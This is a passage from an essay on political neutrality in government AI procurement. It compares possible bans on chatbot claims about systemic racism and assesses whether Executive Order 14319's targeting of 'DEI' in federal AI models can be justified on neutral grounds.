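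| | Original ban alone | Matching bans on both claims | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agency's chatbot | Unequal, but easy to correct | Acceptable if the chatbot can report what research has found | Acceptable only for findings that researchers broadly accept |
| B: the vendor's public product as well | Hard to justify | Hard to justify | Hard to justify |
| C: every provider | Unjustified | Even-handed but illiberal | Unjustified |

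In version A, the agency can give the neutral reason that it should not vouch for a theory that researchers dispute. The same reason applies to the theory's denial, so an agency that bans only one of the two is being inconsistent, which it can fix by banning both. Neither ban should stop the chatbot from giving lending statistics.

Version B is worse because the agency's work gives it no reason to control what the public reads on a private service. The most natural explanation for the rule is that officials want fewer people to believe in systemic racism, or more people if the rule is reversed. Taxpayers who disagree with the officials would be paying for the effort, as with the lacrosse stadium.

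Version C uses force and concerns free expression, which even Rawls's narrow principle covers. It also violates Brettschneider's rule against prohibiting opinions. Banning both sides' opinions would treat the sides alike, so neutrality alone cannot explain what is wrong with it. The objection is that developers and users should be free to take a side.

These judgments do not depend on which party is in power. A ban only on denying systemic racism would be unequal in version A and unjustified in version C for the same reasons.

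### "Ideological dogmas such as DEI"

Executive Order 14319 tells agencies to avoid models that manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The best defence of the order appeals to the neutralists' own principle. Many citizens reject DEI as an account of fairness, and they pay for the government's chatbots too. If developers have trained their models to treat that account as true, an agency that buys one endorses it without any vote or debate. In that case, removing the account doesn't endorse the opposite view, just as taking a crucifix off a classroom wall doesn't establish atheism.

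The order's general ban on partisan judgments gives this defence some support. The order may name DEI only because it was the most common fault at the time, just as a rule against religious favouritism in a Catholic country might mention Catholicism.

The strongest criticism concerns the order's stated reason. Its opening section calls DEI one of the most "destructive" ideologies in AI, which is a judgment about the worth of a disputed view. If that is the reason for the rule, the rule fails neutrality of justification. The order's demand for accuracy is a better reason, but it would apply equally to a model that slanted its answers the other way, and the order gives agencies no example of such a model. The order also condemns what Brettschneider would probably regard, at least in part, as a plausible idea of equal citizenship.

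The order's account of DEI makes this worse because its list of concepts, as Brookings quotes it, also includes "transgenderism". Neutrality matters most here, because the subject is how people live and who they are, not only what they think about policy. An agency chatbot should not tell a transgender user that her life rests on a dogma, or a Muslim father that his beliefs about sex are bigotry. An order that named only his beliefs as a dogma would be as unfair as this one.

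*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that, because people can always contest what counts as bias or truth, the order turns federal contracting into a way to discipline developers whose models serve progressive goals. This goes too far, because the order applies to agencies' own models and no vendor is publicly known to have lost a contract under it. The claim would be accurate if officials used the order to change what companies offer the public.

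A supporter of the order can test its neutrality by imagining that the next president replaces "DEI" with "colour-blindness", the view that institutions should ignore race. Anyone who would call that version partisan has the same reason to object to the present one. Vought's memorandum already omits the DEI example. The order could omit it too, and its general ban would still apply to a model that slanted its answers towards DEI.
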